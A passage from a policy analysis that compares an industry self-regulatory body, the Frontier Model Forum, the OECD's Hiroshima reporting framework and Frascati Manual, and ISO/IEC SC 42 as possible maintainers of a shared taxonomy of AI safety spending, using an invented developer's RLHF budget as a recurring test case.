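Like FINRA, SAFA would be a private, non-profit organisation funded by fees from the firms it regulates. FINRA's authority comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The act requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public to register with a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and to join a self-regulatory association, which in practice means FINRA. FINRA sets examinations for brokers, inspects firms and punishes those that break its rules.

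The SEC supervises FINRA. FINRA usually has to file a proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC then has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or open a fuller review. With all extensions, the process can take up to 240 days. An interpretation of an existing rule can take effect as soon as FINRA files it, but the SEC has 60 days to suspend it. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

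| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported | Frontier Model Forum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who takes part | Nearly all firms that trade securities for the US public, because the law requires it | Undecided, with Meta and many open-model developers outside the first round | Six companies, by choice |
| Who can overrule it | The SEC, then the courts | No government supervisor in the plan | Its members |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out | None for ignoring its advice |
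| Board | More public members than industry members | Undecided | One director from each company |

Industry funding gives companies less leverage over a regulator when membership is compulsory. A brokerage firm that dislikes a FINRA decision must remain a member and keep paying, whereas a developer that disliked a SAFA ruling could leave. Stan notes that the plan's enforcement powers remain undefined, so bad publicity might be SAFA's only way to deter a developer from leaving.

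Self-regulation can fail badly even with a supervisor. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of the 100 heavily traded stocks they examined. Avoiding odd eighths kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, which benefited dealers at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was supposed to police those dealers. The SEC investigated and censured the association in 1996, finding that dealers had too much influence over its regulatory work. The association had to spend another $100 million over five years on oversight and give outsiders at least half the seats on its board.

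A biased taxonomy of safety spending would be harder to catch, because an outside economist can't look up a company's RLHF budget the way Christie and Schultz could look up public prices. Even if someone found that the categories favored SAFA's members, no agency could make SAFA change them.

The companies first asked for a government partner, so the lack of one may be temporary. The White House told them to agree among themselves before it stepped in further, which also leaves room for a supervisor later. But if a supervisor arrived after SAFA had written the categories, the companies would already be using those definitions in their accounts, and changing them would be expensive.

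### If a law relied on the companies' definitions

If Congress required every frontier developer to spend a minimum share on safety and let SAFA define safety, SAFA's members would set the size of a legal duty for competitors outside it. American courts have long been suspicious of such arrangements. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with a majority of miners, fix wages and hours for the whole industry.

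FINRA has mostly survived this objection because the SEC has the final say, but the limits are still changing. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), however, the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because the company did the calculations and a federal agency remained responsible for the outcome.

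These cases suggest that SAFA could draft a definition of safety spending for use in law as long as an agency reviewed it, had the power to change it and formally adopted it. The agency would need enough expertise to disagree with SAFA, or its review would be a formality. The constitutional problem mostly disappears if reporting stays voluntary and no penalty depends on the figures, but that would rule out many of the uses that make a taxonomy worth having, such as enforcing a minimum share.

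### The case for company control

The companies' obvious advantage is that they know their own work, which would help them define terms and test a draft rule on real budgets before publishing it. If Anthropic's and Google's finance departments each applied a draft to 100 of their own projects, they would quickly find the ones they couldn't classify. An outside drafter would have to invent examples or wait for inconsistencies to appear in the first year's reports. Outsiders could get some of the same benefit if companies shared anonymised project descriptions, though the companies would choose which projects to describe.

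Speed is another advantage, since new kinds of work keep appearing. The Forum published four technical reports on safety policies in about fifteen weeks, between late April and early August 2025. It can move this fast partly because it has to persuade only six companies and nobody outside them.

Companies would probably also be more willing to report under rules they wrote. That willingness is weaker evidence of success than it seems, because companies will readily follow rules that make them look good.

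### The companies would be setting their own score

Stan counts Bill Gates among recent critics who think self-regulation is not enough for AI. This criticism is especially strong for a spending taxonomy, because people will judge the companies by the figures it produces. A company that writes lax safety standards still risks an accident, whereas a lax rule about what counts as safety spending would raise its figure immediately without harming it.

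But the members would not always want the same rule. Take the invented company from the earlier budget, with a safety share of 15 percent without RLHF and 35 percent with it. Suppose a rival of the same size spends $200 million on the first three items and $50 million on RLHF. The rival's share is 20 percent without RLHF, five points above the first company's, and 25 percent with it, ten points below. The rival therefore has a reason to argue for leaving RLHF out, and its objections could partly substitute for those of an independent critic.

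This kind of competition protects the public only while companies care mainly about their rank. If they worried more about looking bad to Congress than to each other, they would agree on the broad rule, because counting RLHF raises both shares. A minimum share of a third would divide them again, since the first company could reach it by counting RLHF and the rival could not. The members might then agree to count some other item that lifted everyone above the minimum. Outsiders would see a unanimous decision but could not tell whether the members agreed because the definition was right.

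### Those outside the room

Neither industry body covers all the developers whose spending people want to compare. The Forum has no Chinese members, and Z.ai, the only company that gave the Future of Life Institute a figure for its safety staff, does not belong to it. The Forum defines a frontier model fairly generously, as one that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least a year. But an applicant must also publish guidelines for managing risks, show a record of safety and help pay for the Forum's work. These requirements suit large companies better than small ones.

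SAFA would begin with fewer companies. According to 李, the first round of evaluations would leave out Meta and many developers of open models, who would come under SAFA's standards later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks used to judge whether a model is capable enough. Critics fear the plan would become a barrier to competitors, particularly open-source developers, who would have trouble helping to write the standards.

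The categories themselves could put these developers at a disadvantage. An open-weight developer publishes its model's trained parameters for anyone to download and run, so it has little reason to guard them against theft after release. If the invented company released its models this way and dropped the $70 million for security, its research budget would fall to $930 million and its safety share, excluding RLHF, would fall from 15 percent to under 9 percent. That share would also leave out the safety research that outsiders did on the published model at their own expense.

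A closed developer could answer that publishing a powerful model is a risk, and that a lower safety share fairly reflects that risk. A taxonomy should not settle this disagreement by accident, but it probably would if every drafter came from a company that keeps its best models closed. Meta's seat at the Forum gives developers of open models some representation there, but SAFA's founding group has no comparable member.

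A vote would help outsiders more than an invitation to comment. A small open-weight developer could explain its accounts to the Forum, but the Forum would still consult its members on whether to accept the explanation. Adding a few outside voters would be an easy first reform for the Forum or a new authority. An organisation can take an industry's money without giving it most of the votes, as FINRA does with a board on which public members outnumber industry members.

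### The test case at the Forum

The Forum appears to have no published procedure for disputed classifications, so it would most likely handle a question about classifying RLHF the way it produces its other documents. A working group of company experts would discuss the question, the staff would write a brief, and the members would review the text. Judging by its past output, the Forum could publish a first answer within three to six months. If it held a comment period like the one for jailbreak ratings, outsiders could object before a second version.

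A taxonomy from the Forum might not be much use. Six companies with different budgets would find it easiest to publish a range of practices, in which some members count RLHF as safety work, others count part of it and others leave it out. This would be better than publishing nothing if each company reported which method it used, because readers could adjust the figures. But members would not have to change their methods or justify them to outsiders.

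The Forum could make a fairly modest improvement by asking every member to report its safety share with and without RLHF, then publishing both figures. Members wouldn't have to agree on what RLHF is for, and funders and regulators could each use the figure they needed. A company might still refuse to report both, since competitors could use the difference to estimate roughly what it spends on RLHF.

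### The test case at SAFA

SAFA could take up the question only after it launches, and only if its founders add spending to its tasks. It might then receive cases more naturally than the Forum would. An accredited auditor who found $200 million of RLHF in a company's accounts could ask SAFA how to classify it, and later auditors could follow SAFA's accumulated rulings as precedent.

The reported plans do not establish who would decide. It could be the chief executive, the scientific advisers or the member companies, and each would give the ruling a different standing. If SAFA copied FINRA's faster route, it could issue the ruling as an interpretation that took effect at once. That speed is tolerable for FINRA because the SEC can suspend the interpretation within 60 days. SAFA could create a similar check by letting a panel with no financial stake in the companies suspend its rulings within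 a similar period, provided that the member companies couldn't dismiss the panel.

The ruling would apply at first to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta could keep counting its RLHF however it liked until one of its models crossed SAFA's threshold.

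## Could the OECD maintain it through the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework?

At the OECD, governments would decide what counts as safety work and companies would only comment. Several frontier developers already file public reports on their safety practices with the OECD through the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. The OECD has also maintained the international definition of research and development (R&D) for more than sixty years, which is probably the closest existing thing to a shared taxonomy of safety spending. But different groups manage the reports and the definition, and neither yet covers spending on AI safety.

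### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The G7's leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. That October they agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code has 11 actions, including one on safety research, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. In March 2024 the G7's ministers gave the OECD the job of monitoring who applied the code.

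The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from companies and research institutes. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested it between 9 July and 6 September 2024, as the G7's Italian presidency reported in *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework* (2024). The finished version opened on 7 February 2025, nearly eleven months after the ministers' request.

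*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, counted 24 reports by late November 2025. Japanese organisations filed nine, American ones seven, and Canadian and German ones two each. The other four came from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon reported, as did several Japanese telecoms companies and a preparatory school in South Korea. By May 2026 the total had risen only to 25.

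Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral were not among the 24. Meta and Mistral had sat on the task force that advised on the questionnaire, and fewer than half of its 17 members later filed a report. Chinese developers could not have filed one, because the first version was open only to organisations based in OECD countries, in member countries of the Global Partnership on AI, or in places that had signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI.

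### What the developers answered

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. Section 6 covered research and investment. Its main question began "How does your organization advance research and investment related to the following" and listed topics including security, safety, bias, fairness, interpretability and robustness. Three more questions covered ways to trace AI-generated content, joint safety projects, and social, economic and environmental risks. None of the four called for an amount of money, a number of staff or a quantity of compute.

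The table compares the reports that three frontier developers wrote in April 2025: Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and Google's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The page counts come from the appendix by Bogen and colleagues.

| Developer | Length of report | Answer to the main question on safety research | Amount spent |
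| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 10 pages | Directs readers to five parts of its own Transparency Hub | None given |
| OpenAI | 30 pages | Invests "heavily" in internal research, with four areas listed, and supports outside researchers | None given |
| Google | 28 pages | More than 300 papers on "responsible AI", three recent areas of focus, and the AI Safety Fund | None given |

Google's count of papers is the closest any of them came to a comparable figure, but it is still hard to compare because Google decided what "responsible AI" covers and gave no period for the count. The reports also give some dollar amounts for other things. Google mentioned $120 million for AI education and training, and OpenAI mentioned a $2 million fund, shared with Microsoft, to support AI education.

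The OECD gave companies no rule for where to report RLHF and similar work, and two companies put it in different parts of the same form. In its answers about identifying risks and about data quality, OpenAI wrote that it aligns models to human preferences, but it left this out of its list of safety research. Anthropic mentioned Constitutional AI, a related method in which a model judges answers against written principles, in its answer about the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It didn't list the method under safety research either.

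The form would also need a defined reporting period. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed on 15 April 2025, and the OECD labelled both reports "Q2 2025", though that quarter had begun only two weeks earlier. Such a label is adequate for a description of company policy, but a budget has to be tied to the dates it covers.

### What the OECD made of the first reports

In September 2025 the OECD published Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), which reviewed 20 of the submissions by theme and offered "preliminary insights". Its main finding, as the OECD (2025) put it in a press release, was that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help people understand how models behave. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, written for the regulatory news service MLex, Hersey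 (2025) also noted that the reports varied widely and attributed this partly to the form's lack of structure.

Bogen and colleagues examined that variance and found that thirteen of the 24 organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular systems, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight answered mostly as developers of AI and six mostly as users of other companies' models. Few gave measurements such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the most closely watched companies may give less detail than others because they can link to documents they have already chosen to publish. Links also make it hard to follow a company over time, since it can change the linked pages.

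Google, Microsoft and Amazon help fund Brookings, and one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study was published. The funding doesn't seem to have softened the findings, which are least favorable to large developers.

Better questions would fix some of this, but companies have reasons to prefer vague ones. Bogen and colleagues cite University of Tokyo researchers' interviews with 11 of the reporting organisations, in which interviewees objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports. Bogen and colleagues also expect some companies to resist any change that would expose gaps between them and their competitors. A safety share is a single number that anyone could use to rank companies, so asking for it would probably meet more resistance than anything on the form so far.

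### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a second version of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), the new form is simpler and more structured, covers AI agents, and lets companies refer to tools in an OECD catalogue. It also separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems others have built), so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. The OECD's announcement particularly emphasised small and medium-sized firms.

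More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it by then, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere, the operator of the Paris metro and the online fashion shop Zalando. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had not. Anthropic and Google both reported in the first round and could report again, because a company can file without pledging first. The OECD will include reports it received by 1 September 2026 in its next analysis.

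A form designed for small firms could make it easier to collect detailed reports from large ones. Under the first version, a school and Google were given the same 39 questions, so a question about the cost of a training run would have been irrelevant to most respondents. Now that model developers have their own track, the OECD could ask them for budgets without asking everyone else.

The danger is that the OECD will judge the framework by how many organisations take part. Fifty short reports would look like progress, and a demanding question about spending might lead a few of the largest organisations to drop out. Bogen and colleagues recommended a separate "HAIP-lite" for organisations with limited capacity, so that the main framework could keep its standards, and also suggested adding quantitative measures. The OECD simplified the main framework instead, and its list of changes includes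 nothing about spending. The separate tracks still matter more than the simplification, because they remove the best excuse for not asking about spending.

### The Frascati Manual

The OECD's best credential is the *Frascati Manual*, which is separate from the Hiroshima process. In 1962, national experts met in Frascati, Italy, and agreed on a common way to measure R&D spending. The OECD published the manual the following year, and statisticians around the world still use it, including some outside the OECD. Before the manual, countries' research budgets were hard to compare for much the same reason that companies' safety budgets are today.

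Under the *Frascati Manual 2015*, work counts as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. These five criteria don't mention safety, but applying them could change a company's safety share by changing its R&D total. The invented company has a $1 billion research budget, including $200 million for RLHF. If all of that RLHF were routine, with little uncertainty about its outcome, a strict statistician would exclude it from R&D. The total would fall to $800 million, and the $150 million of safety work other than RLHF would rise from 15 percent of the total to about 19 percent.

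Software has caused the manual's keepers the same kind of trouble that RLHF would cause the keepers of a safety taxonomy. Much of it is ordinary product development, some of it is research, and the same programmers often do both. OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft annex to the manual, offers three questions for software written as part of a larger project:

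1. Is the project as a whole R&D?
2. Is the software necessary to the project?
3. Does the software serve only that project? If it has other uses, the company should count only part of the cost.

A drug company that writes a routine program to record its experiments can therefore count the full cost, even though the program isn't novel. The draft also covers each phase of a machine-learning project. Preparing data counts only if it is an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project. Testing a model may count, depending on the kind of uncertainty the test resolves. Maintaining a finished model almost never counts.

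For some purposes, the draft recommends a looser method that lets one project fall under several headings. For example, a US government survey asks companies what percentage of their R&D was for software, and tells them to include the full cost of any project with software applications, even if it also has other applications. By this measure, software accounted for nearly 43 percent of all business R&D in 2021. The method works as long as nobody adds the percentages for different technologies together, since they can total more than 100.

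None of this makes companies willing to separate safety work from capability work. The draft recounts how Amazon refused to identify R&D in its financial reports to the SEC. Amazon argued that it researches, develops and maintains its products at the same time, so any dividing line would be "imprecise". A frontier developer could make nearly the same argument about safety and capability.

### How the OECD revises a definition

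The Working Party of National Experts on Science and Technology Indicators (NESTI) maintains the Frascati Manual. More than 120 experts from nearly 40 countries and international organisations worked on the 2015 edition for two years. They held an open online consultation, and two OECD committees then endorsed the text. The OECD has revised the manual six times since 1963, about once every nine years up to 2015, though the *Frascati Manual 2002* (2002) was not replaced for thirteen years.

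That is far too slow for AI safety. RLHF for language models did not exist in 2013, and a taxonomy from that year would have had no place for most of what frontier developers now do. But NESTI can deal with particular problems more quickly by issuing guidance that supplements the 2015 edition while leaving it in force. It released the draft software guidance in February 2025 and took comments until 31 March, and the OECD published the final version on 30 June, less than five months after the draft.

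Those five months exclude the time spent writing the draft and the much longer time before anyone started it. The draft concedes that the 2015 edition should have given software more space, and describes software as perhaps the main source of questions the OECD receives about the manual. People who needed an answer in 2016 had to wait nine years for it. In the meantime, tax authorities in Britain, Australia and elsewhere wrote their own guidance because they had to rule on companies' claims for tax relief. A body maintaining a taxonomy of safety spending would face the same pressure if governments tied money or penalties to the figures.

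### Who would be deciding

National experts write the Frascati definitions, and committees of government delegates approve them. Companies can comment but not vote, so a funder who wanted RLHF left out would have to persuade a government. Outside researchers and small developers can't vote either, but they can object during an open consultation before the text is final. This process gives the OECD much more input legitimacy than the Frontier Model Forum, whose directors mostly come from its member companies.

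China's absence is a more serious gap. Chinese companies train some of the world's most capable models, and their government would have no say in definitions that other countries might then apply to them. The *Frascati Manual* on R&D statistics has spread well beyond the OECD's members, and a good definition might too, but no technological rivalry of this sort hindered the manual's adoption. The Hiroshima process has a wider group of supporters, 66 countries and regions by March 2026, that endorse its principles but don't run the reporting framework. Bogen and colleagues found that organisations from 13 of these countries, including the United Arab Emirates, could not report under the framework's first version.

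The OECD has the statistical expertise that AI companies tend to lack. Its statisticians know how people misread survey questions and how changing a definition affects a time series. It has also begun to measure AI spending. Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, estimated how AI investment is distributed across EU countries, with separate figures for items such as specialists' pay, training, and software and databases. But the OECD would have to hire or borrow specialists to distinguish safety research from capability research.

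The risk of capture is higher for the Hiroshima framework than for NESTI, whose members work on national statistics and have no obvious stake in whether an AI company looks responsible. The framework has been closer to industry from the start. OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 organisations on the original task force, of which 14 are companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. The other three are a German research centre, a French testing laboratory and SaferAI, a non-profit. Microsoft also took part in an informal task force on version 2.0, as IT Brief Australia reported, and co-hosted an event on the framework with the OECD in New Delhi in February 2026.

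Most of the people who helped choose the questions worked for organisations that would have to answer them, and the form has no question about spending. This would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, since there is no evidence that the companies kept any question off the form. It is what Wei and colleagues' interviewees called agenda-setting, or at least an opportunity for it.

No one has to check the answers, either. The OECD publishes the reports and analyses them together, but it has no power to inspect a company's records. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts of a report have been audited by an outsider, by whom and when. This information would be useful for a description of company policy, but close to essential for a safety share, which outsiders have no other way to check.

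The OECD could not simply have NESTI write the definitions and the Hiroshima framework collect the figures, because R&D surveys and Hiroshima reports work on opposite principles. The Hiroshima reports are public and name the company, but companies choose what to put in them. R&D surveys collect actual amounts, and many countries require companies to answer them, but statistical offices keep each company's answers secret and publish only totals. A national total would help a government see whether safety spending was rising. It would not show whether Anthropic spends a larger share on safety than OpenAI, and no regulator could use it to enforce a minimum.

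### The test case at the OECD

Under the present Hiroshima framework, each company would describe its work in its own words, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and the OECD would publish what it received. Nobody would decide whether RLHF counts as safety work. Adding a question about safety spending would require revising the form, and the last revision came out almost sixteen months after the original. The answers would be comparable only if the form also defined safety spending.

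The OECD would do best to develop the definition the way it handled software. A working party of national experts, joined by some AI safety researchers, would draft a rule, publish it for six or seven weeks of comment and send a final text to a committee of governments. This would probably take a year to eighteen months from request to publication, if the governments agree. The United States would take part, and its view would have a lot of influence because the rule would mostly affect American companies.

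The software guidance also suggests what the experts might say if they replaced R&D with safety. A commercial RLHF run would fail the first question because the project as a whole is a product, and the invented company would report a safety share of 15 percent. If a safety team ran RLHF on a small model to study whether it learns to deceive the people who rate its answers, the full cost would count as safety spending, even if the training was routine. Both results seem sensible.

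But the company could get a different answer by defining the project more narrowly. British tax guidance, which the draft describes with approval, allows a company to pick out a smaller research project within a larger commercial one. The company might define "teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests" as a separate project. RLHF would then be necessary to that project but would also serve other purposes, so the company would count part of its cost. With the 30 percent split used earlier, the company's share would be 21 percent. If the OECD used the looser method from the American software question, the whole $200 million would count and the share would be 35 percent.

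The experts would therefore have to decide where a project begins and ends, and whether it can count under more than one heading. These questions are narrower than "is RLHF safety work?", and statisticians have long dealt with them. But NESTI writes general rules, and national authorities apply them to particular companies, so a developer that disagreed with a competitor's accounting would have nowhere at the OECD to take the complaint.

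A quicker and more modest step would be to adapt an existing OECD question. *Implementing the OECD Frascati Manual*, a 2022 working paper by Galindo-Rueda and López-Bassols, includes a model survey question on how much of a company's R&D spending goes to new software. The OECD could replace software with "AI safety", ask for the figure with and without RLHF, and add the question to the model developers' track of the Hiroshima form. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon have pledged to fill in that form, but they could leave the new question blank.

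## Could the international standards committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 maintain it?

China, the United States and 47 other countries each have a vote at SC 42, the international committee that writes standards for AI. By contrast, China has no say at the OECD. SC 42 already maintains a vocabulary for AI and a standard that auditors use to certify companies. The committee's main drawback is that it works slowly, since the certification standard took more than three years to write.

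### Who sits on the committee

SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, which set it up in 2017. JTC 1 is the joint committee on information technology of two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country. China's is a government agency, while the US member, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private non-profit.

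ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating members, which must vote on drafts and contribute to meetings, and 26 observers, which may attend and comment. An archived ISO page lists 31 participating members and 16 observers in December 2020. The American standards body ANSI runs the secretariat, and the chair is also American. Irish convenors lead two of the five main working groups, and American, Japanese and Chinese convenors lead one each.

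More than 800 experts do the technical work. National bodies appoint most of them, and many work for technology companies, which can pay for their time. Under the rules ISO/IEC (2026) brought into force in October, experts from national bodies act in a personal capacity, and chairs and convenors must set aside any national position. This guards against rivalry between countries, but loyalty to an employer would matter more in a dispute over RLHF, because an engineer at a frontier developer could help write the rule that determines their employer's safety share.

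### From proposal to publication

An international standard normally goes through six steps:

1. Proposal: a national body or another authorised proposer submits an outline. Participating members vote on it for 12 weeks, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. Two-thirds of those voting have to agree, and at least five have to appoint experts to the project.
2. Working draft: a working group writes the text and continues until its experts reach consensus. This step has no fixed length.
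3. Committee draft: national bodies comment for eight to 16 weeks. The working group revises the text, sometimes more than once, until the chair decides that there is consensus.
4. Enquiry ballot: every national body in ISO and IEC can vote, whether or not it belongs to SC 42. The ballot lasts 12 weeks.
5. Final ballot and publication: if the text changes after the enquiry, national bodies vote again for six weeks. ISO and IEC publish an approved standard within another six.
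6. Review: SC 42 has to decide within five years whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw a first edition. If it confirms the standard, the next review can be up to 12 years away, although it can start a revision at any time.

The ballots, the comment period and publication together take about 44 weeks at their usual lengths (12 + 8 + 12 + 6 + 6). Writing the text and dealing with comments take much longer. Under the new rules, a project that does not reach the final stage within 36 months is cancelled automatically, although a standard can get one extension of up to a year (ISO, 2026).

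The chair has no vote but has considerable influence at the third step. Consensus means general agreement without "sustained opposition" from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides which objections meet that description and can go ahead even if it fails to resolve them. If Chinese developers objected to a definition of RLHF that American developers liked, an American chair would have to judge how much the objection mattered. The losing side could appeal.

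### How many countries could block it

A draft standard passes the enquiry ballot if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The same rules apply to any final ballot. Abstentions and votes against without technical comments don't count.

If all 49 participating members voted yes or no on a safety taxonomy and nobody else voted, 13 countries could block it. Their votes would be about 26.5 percent of the total, which would fail the one-quarter test. The two-thirds test alone would allow 16 votes against, because 33 out of 49 is just over 67 percent.

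Three votes in favour from outside the participating members would let the draft pass despite 13 votes against, because 13 out of 52 is exactly a quarter. If all 26 observers voted too, blocking it would take 19 votes against, or 17 if all the votes against came from participating members. Abstentions make blocking easier. If only 35 participating members took a side and nobody else voted, nine could block the draft.

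SC 42 can also publish two lesser kinds of document, which are easier to approve. The table assumes that all 49 participating members vote and nobody else does.

| Document | Ballot on the finished text | Votes against that would block it | Maximum life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International Standard | 12 weeks, then 6 if the text changes | 13 | None |
| Technical Specification, for a subject still developing | 8 weeks | 17 | None |
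| Publicly Available Specification, for an urgent need | 8 weeks | 25 | 6 years |

SC 42 can adopt another organisation's document as a Publicly Available Specification, so it could take over a taxonomy written by the OECD or the Frontier Model Forum. That would save years of drafting, but it would give whoever wrote the original a large advantage. The rules also allow competing specifications on the same subject, and two competing ISO taxonomies of safety spending would be worse than one from a less prestigious body.

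The thresholds protect the committee fairly well against any one country. If all 49 members voted, the United States and China together would need 11 allies to block a standard. A large developer might find allies more easily than a charity could, because its local offices can often join several countries' national committees. The advantage Büthe and Mattli found in hearing early and agreeing on a position would help such a company in each national committee.

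### What SC 42 has already written

ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's terminology standard, is the closest thing the committee has to a shared taxonomy. The committee first met in April 2018 and published it in 2022. The standard defines terms for AI systems and their properties, such as machine learning and robustness, but doesn't define safety research or sort a developer's work into categories.

The standard soon needed changing. In October 2023, *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (Diab, 2023), by the committee's chair, listed an amendment to add generative AI, the kind of AI for which developers mainly use RLHF. The committee did not publish the amendment in the year to September 2025.

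ISO/IEC 42001, the certification standard, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including how it sets policies, assigns responsibility and assesses risks. The committee set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 and approved the project a year later (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). The standard was published in December 2023, 38 months after approval, which would probably only just meet the new time limit.

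This standard doesn't define safety research either. An organisation chooses its own objectives for AI, within the standard's requirements, and auditors check whether it manages AI accordingly. Two companies could both be certified even if only one of them counted RLHF as safety research. A shared taxonomy would have to be much more prescriptive, which would probably make it harder to agree on.

SC 42 had 40 published documents and 61 active projects in September 2025. The new areas of work in its business plan include incident reporting, testing and AI in financial services, but not safety research effort or spending. One area is listed only as "taxonomy". SC 42 had earlier agreed to hold ballots on two taxonomies, one of AI methods and capabilities and the other of transparency. Neither title suggests a classification of research budgets.

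The committee's experts may also mean something different by safety. One of its joint groups works on functional safety, the engineering discipline of keeping equipment from causing harm when something fails, which is valuable for factory robots and cars. The Singapore Consensus leaves out self-driving cars, so SC 42's experts might have to argue about the taxonomy's scope before they could classify work such as RLHF. The committee's business plan lists artificial general intelligence only as a "potential" topic for one working group, five or more years away.

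### Who gets a hearing

Outside organisations can join SC 42 as liaisons. They can't vote, but the committee has to treat their comments like those from countries. ISO's list of liaisons includes the OECD, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the Partnership on AI, but not the Frontier Model Forum or any government's AI safety institute. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law has a more limited role in a working group. SC 42 also has links to other standards committees, including those for cinematography, dentistry and escalators, which reflects how much of its work concerns ordinary uses of AI.

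A full liaison has to be a non-profit whose membership is open to applicants from around the world or a broad region. Two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote also have to approve it. A research institute without members would probably have to send its experts through a national body instead. The head of its country's delegation would still cast the vote, after the national body had weighed its other interests.

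Taking part in SC 42 costs more in staff time than in meeting expenses. The committee has recently met in Berlin, Vienna, Seoul, Versailles and Delhi, but hosts can't charge a fee and about half of the roughly 250 people at each plenary join online. Someone who wanted to influence a taxonomy would have to follow drafts and calls for about three years, and the business plan mentions "call fatigue" among people who already take part. A company with a standards department can spare the staff time more easily than a charity with five researchers.

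Attendance at the parent committee shows that participation can be uneven. *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026) counts 47 national bodies as taking part in the committee's work. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) recorded 25 participating members and one observer at its plenary in São Paulo in May 2026. Brazil and Peru were the only Latin American countries there, and Nigeria and South Africa the only African ones.

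ISO and IEC are trying to widen participation. Developing countries make up about a third of SC 42's members, though its only listed African officer is a South African co-convenor. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) reports in its newsletter that its information security committee is the only one in ISO with a plan for gender balance. The committee held a workshop on the subject in March 2026, and 62 of the 90 participants joined online.

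These efforts mostly address nationality and gender. SC 42 also set out to involve consumer and societal groups. The results it reported were a new project proposed by the OECD, a work plan with the World Economic Forum and more member countries. All of this is useful, but none of it brings in many independent AI safety researchers.

### What an international standard would add

A taxonomy from SC 42 would be easier to use in law than one from the Frontier Model Forum. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments are generally expected to base technical rules on international standards where they exist. Countries can adopt an ISO standard as a national one, and a customer or funder can require it in a contract. European standards under the AI Act follow a separate process.

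SC 42 has also helped to create a system of auditors by publishing ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025. This standard sets requirements for the organisations that certify companies under 42001. If SC 42 wrote a spending taxonomy that auditors could check, these organisations might examine a developer's safety budget during their existing visits. They would need some accounting expertise, but they would have access to project records, which the OECD's voluntary framework does not give anyone.

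SC 42 would not collect the figures, so another organisation would have to receive reports and publish comparisons. SC 42 also could not make developers use the standard, so adoption would depend on governments, customers and funders asking for it. However, Chinese developers might more readily accept a definition that China had voted on than one from the OECD.

ISO and IEC sell most of their standards. This would matter more for a safety taxonomy than for a standard used mainly by manufacturers, because a journalist or small charity would need the rules to check a company's claim that it spends 35 percent of its research budget on safety. In April 2023, SC 42 supported a request to make its terminology standard free. It could support a similar request for a taxonomy, preferably before drafting began.

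The committee would probably outlast most of the other candidates. Its work doesn't depend on one company or government, and a national body that wants to give up a secretariat has to give notice. JTC 1 has also maintained definitions over a long period. In November 2025 it approved a revision of its general vocabulary for information technology, which it will split into 22 parts (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025).

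### The test case at SC 42

Someone would first have to propose the project. A frontier developer can't do this directly, but its country's national standards body can, as can the OECD, which is a full liaison. If participating members approved a proposal in April 2027 and the work took as long as it did for ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42 would publish the taxonomy in about June 2030. A Technical Specification might be ready by the end of 2028, because it can skip the committee draft and the enquiry ballot.

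National bodies would most easily agree on a broad principle, such as counting work whose main purpose is to reduce harm. Under that principle, the invented company could defend a safety share of either 15 or 35 percent, depending on what it said its RLHF was mainly for, so the standard would postpone the dispute.

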